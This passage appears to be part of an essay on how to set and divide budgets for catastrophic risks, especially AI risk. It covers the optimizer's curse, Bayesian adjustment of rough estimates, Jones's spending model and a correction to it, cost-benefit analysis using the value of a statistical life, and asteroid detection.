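Suppose three projects are all worth zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average, so a donor who believes it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 30 such projects, the average disappointment is about 2. The bias shrinks when the projects differ in true value. If the true values of three projects are spaced one standard deviation apart, the donor picks the best project 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected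 that last figure from the 0.22 in the original paper, which resulted from a mistake in their simulation.

A global health report greatly underestimated the cost of treating intestinal worms. Its figure of $3.41 per year of healthy life made the treatment the second-best buy of all the health programmes in the report. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* describes five errors in the spreadsheet behind that figure. One was the assumption that a kind of cognitive impairment affected about 22% of Latin American schoolchildren, rather than about 0.23%. Correcting the errors raised the cost to $326.43. GiveWell thought this was too pessimistic and put the true cost at $30 to $80, so deworming remained promising. An equally large error in the other direction would have pushed the treatment far down the list, where donors would have had little reason to look at it.

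The optimizer's curse is worse when some estimates are much rougher than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 projects whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. Half were "grounded", with errors of 50 lives, and half were "speculative", with errors of 200. A donor who took the highest estimate chose a speculative project 93% of the time, and that choice was usually wrong. A donor who ignored every speculative project saved nearly twice as many lives.

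Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior before ranking, using the same formula as Karnofsky's. When the prior mean is zero, this amounts to multiplying the estimate by

1 ÷ (1 + (standard deviation of errors ÷ standard deviation of true effects)²)

Estimates for the grounded projects get a weight of 0.8 and those for the speculative projects get 0.2, so a speculative project needs an estimate four times as high to rank equally with a grounded one. With these weights, titotal's simulated donor chose correctly about 75% of the time and saved more lives than with either of the simpler rules.

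A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worried that the curse applies when comparing AI safety research with cash transfers to poor people, because the value of the research is so much less certain. That is a good reason to discount the research more heavily, but titotal's simulation assumes that the true effects of speculative projects vary only as much as those of grounded ones. If the true effects of speculative projects had a standard deviation of 400 lives, their weight would also be 0.8, and the best of them would usually be the best project overall. Supporters of AI safety believe something like this, since a project that prevented extinction would save billions of people, but nobody can observe the true effects to check.

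### Does the adjustment rule out existential risk charities?

The most detailed reply to Karnofsky was *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Kaas, 2013). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety charity co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, funded the essay.

Kaas first warns against counting the prior twice. Someone who lowers an estimate because it looks too good to be true has already applied a prior, so a donor who shrinks it again will correct too much. Greaves and MacAskill, for instance, used deliberately cautious figures for what AI safety spending achieves.

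His main argument is that the adjustment defeats the case for the best existential risk charities only if the prior is extreme. He illustrates Karnofsky's point with an invention that has a 50% chance of doing 1 unit of good, a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing 100, and otherwise does none. An analyst reports that it does 100. The analyst finds the true value half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random. A report of 100 is therefore four times as likely if the invention does 100 units as if it doesn't, which raises the probability that it does to about 4 in 10,000. The expected value is still only about 0.54 units, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the invention does 1 unit.

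But suppose the best outcome is 100,000 units instead of 100. After the same report, the expected value is about 40. To bring it back to 0.54, the donor would need to have started with a probability of about 1 in 10 million, and to have some reason for choosing a number that low.

Kaas took his figure for AI from a talk by Anna Salamon, who estimated that research on AI risk saved eight lives in expectation for every dollar. If international aid saves a life for $1,000, the research saves more lives per dollar in expectation even if there is only a 1 in 5,000 chance that Salamon was right and the research otherwise achieves nothing. Kaas thought her estimate was probably too high, but not by a factor of 10,000.

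More cautious estimates leave much less room for error. With a baseline risk of 5%, Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply a cost of about $250 per life, counting only people alive today. That is one-twentieth of the cost at a charity that saves a life for $5,000. A donor should therefore choose the other charity if they think the $250 figure has less than a 1 in 20 chance of being right and the money otherwise achieves nothing. Holding that view does not require an extreme prior. Kaas's argument is therefore strong against anyone who dismisses an estimate of eight lives per dollar without giving a reason, but weaker against someone who doubts the later estimates and gives little weight to future people.

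Karnofsky replied in the comments that he thought the adjustment ruled out a charity that relies on the size of the stakes and offers no strong case for its own effectiveness. He said he had never thought it ruled out existential risk charities in general. He had taken the same position when GiveWell interviewed MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. According to *People neglect small probability events*, GiveWell said it would not endorse the institute unless it passed "the basic hurdles of credibility and workable approach", however large the potential benefit.

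He also said that a claim with a low prior can still be established. If someone generates a random whole number between 1 and 10^100, the chance of any particular number is tiny, yet most people will immediately believe the announced result. They can do so because a person who misreported the number would be very unlikely to name that one in particular. But far more charities claim to be extraordinarily effective than actually are, so a charity making this claim needs evidence that it would be unlikely to have if the claim were false.

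Tracking asteroids passes this test. Kaas puts the risk of an extinction-level impact at about one in a million per century, and calculates that ruling out an imminent one took about $100 million of searching, or roughly $10,000 per expected life saved. This tiny probability is based on the record of past impacts, and astronomers can show which asteroids they have found. Karnofsky later co-founded Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which has become the largest charitable funder of AI safety.

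### What would narrow the error for AI safety work?

In his follow-up post, Karnofsky showed how much independent estimates can help. If *K* estimates agree on a value of *X*, and each has an error as large as *X*, the posterior mean can be at most √*K*/2 standard deviations above the prior mean. That limit is 0.5 for one estimate, 1 for four, and 5 for 100. Estimates that share data and assumptions count for less, and most estimates for AI safety share both. Checking a single calculation from several angles can therefore be more useful than producing another one like it.

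Kaas adds that repeated evidence about one step has limited value while the other steps remain uncertain. For example, a research project might have to produce a working method, get companies to use it, and thereby prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. If the estimate of each step could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and the errors are independent, each step adds 1 to the variance of the total error on the logarithmic scale.

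The table shows how the answer changes as evidence settles the steps. It uses invented figures, assuming that a typical untested project does a hundredth as much good per dollar as malaria nets, with a standard deviation of one power of ten, and that this project is estimated to do 20 times as much good per dollar as nets.

| Steps still uncertain | Error variance | Expected good per dollar, compared with malaria nets |
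|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 0.5 times |
| Two | 2 | 0.7 times |
| One | 1 | 1.7 times |

The project's estimated value is 20 times that of nets in every row, but the project becomes the better choice only after evidence has settled two of the three steps. Evidence can also lower the estimate. If testing two steps cut it from 20 times the value of nets to twice their value, the project's expected value would be about half that of nets, and the donor should buy nets.

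Some of this evidence is fairly easy to get. One team of researchers can hide a fault in an AI model and see whether a new method helps another team find it. They can repeat the test on more capable models to see whether the method still works. Funders can check whether companies use the results of earlier grants, and ask the companies' engineers whether they would have developed the same thing anyway. Funders can also publish their calculations so that critics can look for mistakes like those in the deworming spreadsheet.

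The last step is much harder to test. The best available evidence is probably how often the method stops smaller failures of the kind that might lead to a catastrophe, but this doesn't show whether it would work on a system capable of causing one. GiveWell faces a milder version of this problem with deworming. The evidence for its main expected benefit, higher income, comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment. GiveWell multiplies the measured effect by 0.13 for this reason, according to titotal. Estimates of how much AI safety work lowers the risk of extinction aren't based on even one experiment, so it is hard to justify discounting them less.

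A high but rough estimate can still be a good reason to pay for more evidence. In the example, a donor with $100 million should buy malaria nets if all three steps are uncertain. But it could be worth spending the first $1 million to test whether the method works and whether companies would use it, because the results might change where the other $99 million should go.

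## What does cost-benefit analysis recommend when the risk is small?

A donor with $100 million has to find the best use for a fixed sum, but a government can also change the size of the sum, because every dollar it doesn't spend on safety can stay with taxpayers. Economists use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much the government should spend. They express the benefits of a policy in dollars and compare them with its costs, which requires putting a dollar value on small changes in the risk of death.

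### The value of a statistical life

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* explains how agencies put a price on preventing a death. Some ask people what they would pay to lower their risk of dying this year by, for example, 1 in 10,000. Others look at what people pay for bike helmets and smoke alarms, or at how much extra employers have to pay for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That sum is called the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

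These figures are based on small risks. They become less reliable as the risk grows, because someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 in 100 chance.

The figures also reflect American incomes. In 2004 the judge Richard Posner used only $50,000 per life and put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, an estimate that *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) still uses. At the American figure of $10 million each, the lives of eight billion people would be worth $80,000 trillion. Lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million is worth $600 million using Posner's estimate and $80 billion using the American figure.

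### Jones's model

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) is the most direct attempt to calculate a budget for AI risk. Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

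In the model, a typical person divides an income *y* between consumption, *c*, and spending on safety, *x*. At the end of a single period, AI kills everyone with probability *δ*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. The person chooses *x* to maximise

*u*(*c*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *βV*

Here *u*(*c*) is the benefit of consumption during the period, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life after it, and *β* discounts that value because it comes later. The person should keep spending on safety until the next dollar of lost consumption costs as much as the extra chance of survival is worth:

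*u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*)*βV*

The risk depends on spending as follows:

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀*e*^(−*αx*)

Without spending, the risk is *δ*₀. Spending can remove at most a share *φ* of it, and *α* measures how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk, so returns diminish.

Jones's baseline uses these values:

- The risk without any spending is 1%.
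- Half of it is removable, so no budget can bring the risk below 0.5%.
- Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, which would bring the risk down to 0.75%.
- The period lasts ten years.
- A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption. By the end of the period the person has fewer years left, so after discounting the figure is about 120 years.

The baseline counts only people alive today. With these values, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

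| Assumption | Best spending per year (share of GDP) | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
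| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Making the spending more effective can lower the best budget, because a smaller sum then removes most of the risk that money can remove.

Jones also ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of that risk that spending could remove ranged from 0% to 100%, and the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate ranged from 0% to 99%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs. When Jones let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with a best budget of zero fell to 12.8%. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most cases, and he kept that conclusion when he published the paper as a book chapter.

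### When the best budget is zero

Because returns diminish in this model, the first dollar does more than any later one. If the first dollar isn't worth spending, nothing is. At zero spending, the risk falls at a rate of *αφδ*₀, so the first dollar costs more than it is worth when

*α* × *φδ*₀ × *βV*/*u*′(*y*) < 1

The product of the last two terms is the person's willingness to pay, the most they would give up to remove all of the removable risk. In the baseline, that is 0.5% of 120 years' consumption, or 60% of a year's income.

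To interpret *α*, let *ξ* be the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP eliminates, and let *T* be the length of the period in years. One year's GDP is 1/*T* of the period's income, so *e*^(−*α*/*T*) = 1 − *ξ*, which makes *α* equal to −*T* ln(1 − *ξ*), or roughly *ξT*. The best budget is therefore zero when

effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1

At a 1% risk, willingness to pay is 0.6 and the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. At a 0.1% risk, willingness to pay falls to 0.06 and the product to 0.3, so the best budget is zero. Using the exact logarithm instead of the approximation gives products of 4.2 and 0.42, which lead to the same conclusions. A tenfold fall in the risk therefore cuts the best budget from a sixth of GDP to zero. The best budget also falls to zero if the risk stays at 1% but the spending is a fifth as effective.

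The best budget can be exactly zero only because the first dollar has a limited effect in this risk function. If the reduction in risk were instead proportional to the square root of spending, the first few dollars would be extremely productive, and the best budget would never be zero. It would, however, be proportional to the square of the risk, so if 1% of GDP is right for one level of risk, about 0.01% is right for a risk ten times smaller. Nobody knows which curve is closer to the truth. The curve could also start flat, if safety research achieves nothing until it reaches a certain scale, and then the value of the first dollar would be a poor guide to the value of a large programme.

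### Does the 15.8% hold up?

The baseline result in the March 2025 working paper, spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, doesn't fit the paper's own figures. That spending totals 1.58 years' GDP, or about $134,000 per person, and removes two thirds of the removable risk. But the typical person in the model would pay only 0.6 of a year's GDP to remove all of it.

The cause seems to be that the calculation includes ten years of spending when working out how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when working out the cost. We can check this without the model. Spending a year's GDP costs $85,000 per person and lowers the risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, produces only about 40 cents of benefit.

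Counting the full cost removes the number of years from the zero-spending condition. At a 1% risk the product is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, or 0.42 with the exact logarithm. Both are below 1, so the best budget in Jones's baseline is zero. The correction is a factor of ten, so each original answer now applies to a risk ten times larger. A 10% risk justifies spending 15.8% of GDP a year and a 5% risk 8.3%, but a risk below about 2.4% justifies no spending. Most of the runs in the main simulation would also give zero.

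The corrected model still implies a very large budget if the chance of extinction within a decade is above 10%, as Evan Hubinger believes, but no budget at all if the chance of extinction by 2100 is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimate.

But the correction doesn't show that a 1% risk is too small to justify spending, because the effectiveness figures are assumptions. Nobody has measured them, which is why Jones chose a wide range. If spending a year of American GDP, about $28 trillion, removes a quarter of a 1% risk along Jones's curve, the first $1 billion lowers the probability of catastrophe by only about 1 in 8 million. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate, the first $1 billion would remove at least 1% of the risk. With a baseline of 1%, that lowers the probability by 1 in 10,000, about 800 times as much. It would save 33,000 American lives in expectation, worth $330 billion.

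Both views could be partly right. A few billion dollars might pay for very productive research, while the next trillion achieves little because the good projects and qualified researchers have run out. Jones's curve can't describe this pattern because it uses a single number to set the effect of spending at every level.

Even very productive spending doesn't justify an unlimited budget. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a result from information security, which Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb proved in 2002, to the control of AI agents. Under broad assumptions, an organisation should never spend more than about 37% of an expected loss on preventing it, and often much less. For a risk that falls along a curve like Jones's, the reason is fairly simple. If the first dollar prevents *k* dollars of expected loss, the best budget as a share of the removable loss is

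ln(*k*) ÷ *k*

This share is largest when *k* is about 2.7, where it equals 37%. When *k* is 1 or less, the best budget is zero. With Greaves and MacAskill's figure, *k* is 330 and the share is 1.8%. If each further billion dollars also removed 1% of the remaining risk, the United States should spend about $580 billion in total. That is 0.2% of GDP a year for ten years, far below 15.8%, even though the money does far more good.

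*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) also disputes the initial risk, objecting that Jones and others assume a misaligned superintelligence will harm people. Someone who thinks it has only a 50% chance of doing so should halve the part of the risk that comes from misalignment, which could be enough to reduce the best budget to zero.

### Paying to remove the risk completely

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner arrive at much larger sums in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a planner who acts for all of humanity and can buy a guarantee that advanced AI will be safe by giving up a share of everyone's consumption every year, for ever. In return, people enjoy an economy that grows by 5% to 40% a year.

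Growiec and Prettner consider a 1% chance that AI kills everyone immediately and, if it doesn't, a 1% chance that it does so 50 years later. They find that a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove both risks. With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, the figure is 25%. To remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5%.

These results use logarithmic utility, in which halving consumption always costs the same amount of well-being, however rich people are. Giving up a share *f* of consumption for ever then costs −ln(1 − *f*)/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the discount rate. Removing a probability *p* of immediate extinction gains *pW*, where *W* is the value of the whole future. Setting the two equal gives

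*f* = 1 − *e*^(−*pρW*)

With 5% growth and a 5% discount rate, *ρW* is about 12, which gives the following results.

| Chance of immediate extinction | Share of consumption worth giving up every year to remove it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 69% |
| 1% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% |
| One in a million | 0.001% |

Willingness to pay to eliminate a small risk shrinks roughly in proportion to the risk but never reaches zero. Optimal spending can be zero in Jones's model because spending only partly reduces the risk, and the reduction may not be worth its cost. Growiec and Prettner leave that cost out. If giving up consumption lowered a 1% risk only to 0.9%, it would be worth giving up at most about 1.2% of consumption, a tenth of what it would be worth giving up to eliminate the risk.

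They conclude that the world is underinvesting in AI safety on a "colossal" scale, but that conclusion also depends on how much additional spending would reduce the risk, which they don't model.

The sums also depend heavily on how people value consumption. Growiec and Prettner's figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as they need to survive. If the true ratio is 100, the planner would pay about 5% instead of 11% to remove a 1% risk. In the version that Growiec and Prettner consider more realistic, which assumes more aversion to risk, people are already so close to the maximum possible well-being that the planner would give up almost all consumption to avoid extinction. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, that planner would refuse to build advanced AI if the chance of immediate extinction were above 0.28%, whereas a planner with logarithmic utility would accept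 a chance of up to 45%.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis without longtermism

Shulman and Thornley avoid most of these difficulties by testing a specific list of projects with the methods that US agencies already use. The list includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the projects to cost less than $400 billion over ten years, including up to $10 billion for AI.

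They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and judge that the package would lower the chance of one in the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation deliberately uses cautious values:

1. At least five in every nine people die in such a catastrophe, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
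3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years, as if all the benefits came at the end, reduces this to $646 billion.

The package is therefore worth about 1.6 times its cost. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the case for it doesn't depend on longtermism. With less cautious assumptions, including a 0.5 percentage point fall in risk, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

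The cautious result holds by a fairly narrow margin. Some health economists value years of life instead of whole lives. At $100,000 per year of life, the benefit is only $412 billion, and at the older threshold of $50,000, the benefit would be about half the cost. Shulman and Thornley think that many individual projects would still pass at the lower figure.

The 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claiming that the projects would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They have better evidence for pandemics, which have a historical record with no equivalent for AI. Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, and a pandemic that bad happens about once a century. Lowering the annual chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year,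 more than the pandemic projects cost.

Considered separately, spending $10 billion on the AI part of the package is worthwhile on the cautious values if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe in the next decade by at least 1 in 65,000. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, which covers a century, implies a reduction of about 1 in 10,000 for that sum even if the baseline risk is only 0.1%, which would be enough to justify the spending. Jones's baseline assumption implies a reduction of about 1 in 800,000, which is far too small.

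If the risk is tiny, the same method strictly limits how much a government should spend on reducing it. Under Shulman and Thornley's cautious values, eliminating a one-in-a-million risk would be worth about $650 million to the United States. A government that put the chance of an AI catastrophe this decade at one in a million should therefore refuse a $10 billion programme, even one certain to work, but accept a $100 million programme that would halve the risk.

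The argument from future generations has no such limit. If losing all future generations is an overwhelming loss, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on people today for minute reductions in risk. It might pay scientists high salaries not to work on slightly dangerous technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave, and fund these measures by cutting pensions and medical care. Shulman and Thornley think a democracy could not use this argument, because voters would reject such a government. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, people would pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them, and Shulman and Thornley believe this would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

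That second claim is harder to accept if some effective measures cost more than people alive today would pay. They suggest that longtermists persuade the public to want projects that mainly help later generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation.

Cost-benefit analysis by a single country can also recommend spending too little, because it usually leaves out the lives saved abroad. A $1 trillion project that lowered the global risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail an American cost-benefit test under cautious assumptions, which put its benefit to Americans at $646 billion. It could pass easily if several countries shared the cost.

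### Regulation and the precautionary principle

Governments can also reduce AI risk through regulation, which takes little public money but may delay or prevent some of AI's benefits. The legal scholar John McGinnis sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks now (quoted in Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). He argues that AI's benefits are substantial and certain, whereas experts don't agree that there is any existential risk, and that regulators should wait until they know more. He would rather governments subsidise the development of safe AI.

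Suppose, to use invented figures, that AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine, and that a safety rule would delay this by a year, so a million people would die who could have been saved. If we count only the eight billion people alive today, the rule is worthwhile when it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. If the whole risk is 1 in 10,000, no rule can lower it by that much, and McGinnis is right. If the risk is 5%, the rule only has to remove more than a four-hundredth of it.

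His point about disagreement among experts is therefore not enough by itself to justify waiting for better evidence. Waiting makes sense if regulators will still be able to act once they have that evidence. This is true of many harms from AI, but not of a system that has already escaped human control.

Druzin and his colleagues reply with the precautionary principle, under which governments should not wait for scientific proof before acting against serious or irreversible harm. In the best-known version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". Druzin and his colleagues argue that the principle extends beyond the environment and obliges states to regulate AI. Under a stronger version, developers would have to prove that a product is safe before selling it.

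Critics of AI regulation often cite *Laws of Fear* (2005), in which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that strong forms of the precautionary principle forbid regulation, inaction and everything in between, because each carries some risk. But Druzin and colleagues point out that Sunstein made an exception for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. For these he proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", under which regulators may adopt a large margin of safety but should choose the least costly way of achieving it. An article in Lawfare similarly argues that Narayanan and Kapoor overlook the long history of regulating uncertain risks.

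This principle is a good answer to anyone who says governments should do nothing until scientists agree, but it is much less help in deciding how much to do. The least costly way to achieve a given level of safety could be a reporting requirement or a ten-year halt to AI research, depending on the level, and the principle gives no way to choose the level. Sunstein's exception applies only when nobody can assign a probability. A government that is confident the risk is at least 1%, or at most one in a million, can already compare some costs with some benefits.

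## How should a budget be divided among several catastrophic risks?

A government that accepts the case for a $10 billion AI programme still has to pay for pandemic preparedness and arms control out of the same taxes. Each dollar should go where it would do the most good. People usually fund the best projects first, so moving money into a cause lowers the value of its next dollar, and taking money out raises it. Money should therefore be moved between causes until the last dollar does equal good in each, at which point no further move can improve the total. Economists call this equalising marginal returns.

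### Dividing a budget when returns diminish

Suppose returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of spending on a cause saves the same number of lives. If spending *x* on a cause does *w* ln(*x*) of good, where *w* is the cause's weight, the next dollar does *w*/*x*. For *w*/*x* to be equal everywhere, spending on each cause must be proportional to its weight:

share of the budget = weight of the cause ÷ sum of all the weights

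A cause with 1% of the total weight therefore gets 1% of the budget.

Each risk's weight in the budget depends on its expected loss and the share of that loss that doubling the spending on it would remove. The table uses invented figures to divide $1 billion among three extinction risks, counting only people alive today.

| | Threat A | Threat B | Threat C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of extinction | 1% | 0.1% | 10% |
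| Expected deaths | 80 million | 8 million | 800 million |
| Share of the risk that each doubling removes | 1% | 2.5% | 1 in 80,000 |
| Expected lives saved by each doubling | 800,000 | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Best allocation | $792 million | $198 million | $10 million |

Threat C is by far the most likely, but it gets only 1% of the budget because spending does so little to reduce it. With this division, saving one more life would cost about $690, whichever of the three threats the money went to.

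Donors also have to allow for what others spend. Suppose a donor has $1 billion, and others already spend $900 million on threat A and $50 million each on threats B and C. Threat C already has more than its share of the combined $2 billion, so the donor should give it nothing, and should give about $660 million to threat A and $340 million to threat B.

The formula assigns some money to every cause with any weight, because logarithmic returns make the first few dollars extremely productive. If the first dollars are less productive than that, the best budget for a small risk can be zero, as in Jones's model. The logarithmic rule is therefore more reliable for dividing money among established fields than for deciding whether to start a new one.

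Diminishing returns also limit how long one cause can remain the best use of additional money. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill say they aren't sure their thesis would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its GDP on the best projects for the long-term future. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney take the standard argument for longtermism as correct and ask how far-reaching a version it supports. Someone can accept that the next billion dollars should go to preventing extinction without accepting that the next trillion should.

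### When many hypotheses have a tail

Many threats besides AI have a non-zero probability of causing an enormous loss, and they can't all be funded first. If a thousand such threats were weighted equally, each would get a thousandth of the budget.

For example, Kent (2026) suggests in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* that physics beyond quantum theory might make much more powerful computers possible, and therefore much more powerful AI. He would prefer people to discover this while they are still designing AI systems, rather than leave the discovery to AI systems that design themselves. He estimates a 1% chance that such an advance will come from new kinds of measurement in the medium term, and a 1% chance that it will come from physical laws connected with consciousness in the same period.

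Kent doesn't think these figures settle the matter. Before acting on a large product of probability and impact, he wants a lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the impact, and a "horizon scan" for other hypotheses with an equal or larger product.

The lower bound matters because people can easily confuse a risk that nobody has ruled out with one that somebody has found. In 2000, Kent criticised physicists who argued that a particle collider was safe because its chance of destroying the Earth was at most 2 in 100,000. He was right not to be reassured, since a probability at that limit would mean about 100,000 expected deaths. But the true probability could have been anywhere from zero up to that limit, so 100,000 deaths would have been a poor figure for ranking the collider against other threats.

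Kent also writes that credences a thousand times smaller than his would still justify research, unless worries about Pascal's mugging require a very large discount. This is harder to accept because, at a probability of 1 in 100,000, the horizon scan would have to include a huge number of other speculative ideas, and the same argument could apply to most of them.

The scan should also compare the effects of funding. Learning about new physics sooner might give people more control over AI, or it might speed up the development of systems they can't control. A modest research programme could still be worthwhile because theoretical physics is cheap, but its supporters need evidence about which effect is larger.

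### Why catastrophes can't be judged one at a time

The logarithmic rule treats the good done in one cause as independent of what people do about the others. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2015) shows that this assumption can fail when the projects are large. It may be a mistake to avert every one of several catastrophes, even if averting each one alone would be worth more than it costs.

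In the simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date unless prevented, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and at that date. With Weitzman's *η* set at 2 and no discounting, welfare is minus the sum of 1/consumption in the two periods.

| | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
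| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, because people would give up 40% of their consumption to prevent either catastrophe and prevention costs only 35%. But paying for one project leaves them poorer now and with less to fear later, so they would give up only 33% of their remaining consumption to prevent the other catastrophe. That is less than the 35% cost, so the best policy is to prevent exactly one.

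Dealing with the worst threat first can also be a mistake. In another example, preventing one catastrophe costs a third of consumption and is worth half of it. Preventing either of two others costs 20% of consumption and is worth 37.5%. If society could prevent only one, it should choose the first, but if it can prevent more than one, the best policy is to prevent the other two and not the first.

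Many small projects can cause the same difficulty as a few large ones. Suppose society faces a long list of threats, and preventing each one costs 1.5% of consumption and is worth 2%. With *η* at 2, Martin and Pindyck find that society should prevent only 17 of them, however long the list is. It should not fund the eighteenth project, even though that project's benefits exceed its costs when it is considered alone.

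If governments can choose how far to reduce each threat, the equal-marginal rule applies again, in a stricter form. Under fairly standard assumptions about costs, the ratio of marginal benefit to marginal cost should be the same for every threat and greater than one. The more society gains from its other projects, the higher the ratio has to be. This complication disappears when *η* is 1, and society should then prevent every catastrophe whose prevention is worth more than it costs.

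Martin and Pindyck also apply their method to rough estimates for seven threats, which don't include AI. Preventing any one of the seven, considered alone, is worth more than it costs. With *η* at 2, society should prevent all of them except earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. With *η* at 4, it should prevent the climate catastrophe, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. A climate catastrophe is unlikely but very severe in their figures, so preventing it matters more to people who are more averse to risk.

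These interactions hardly matter for AI safety spending at its present level. Charitable funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, less than 0.002% of annual world output. The interactions would matter a great deal for a programme that cost a tenth of GDP.

Extinction also differs from the losses in this model, which leave survivors poorer and so give them more reason to avoid the next catastrophe. Nobody survives an extinction, so other extinction risks make preventing this one less valuable, as Thorstad argued about background risk. Suppose humanity faces two independent extinction risks of 50% each. Removing one raises the chance of survival from 25% to 50%, and then removing the other raises it to 100%. Large extinction risks are therefore worth tackling together. If each risk is only 1%, removing the first adds 0.99 percentage points and removing the second adds 1, so the value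 of removing one barely depends on whether the other is removed.

### Asteroids: a small risk and a cheap remedy

Governments have spent money on reducing at least one extinction risk that really is tiny. An asteroid or comet at least ten kilometres wide hits the Earth about once every 150 million years. *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry 2021) assumes that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would give people a 1 in 20 chance of preventing the harm. The 1 in 20 is a placeholder, since nobody has ever had to stop an impact. On these assumptions, searching for such objects lowers the probability of extinction this century by about 1 in 3 billion.

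The search was also cheap. According to *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, an American survey had found more than 90% of the nearby asteroids over one kilometre wide by 2012, at a cost of $71 million. Thorstad quotes Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that early detection work cost 14 cents per expected life saved. The June 2021 version of their paper implies about 20 cents, assuming 10^18 future people. Newberry uses a more recent cost of about $600 million.

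The table shows how the result depends on the cost and on whose lives count.

| Lives counted | Cost per life if detection cost $71 million | Cost per life if detection cost $600 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 future people, extinction only | 20 cents | $1.80 |
| 10^14 future people, extinction only | $2,100 | $18,000 |
| Eight billion people alive today, extinction only | $27 million | $225 million |
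| People alive today, impacts by objects 1 to 10 km wide | $3,700 | $31,600 |

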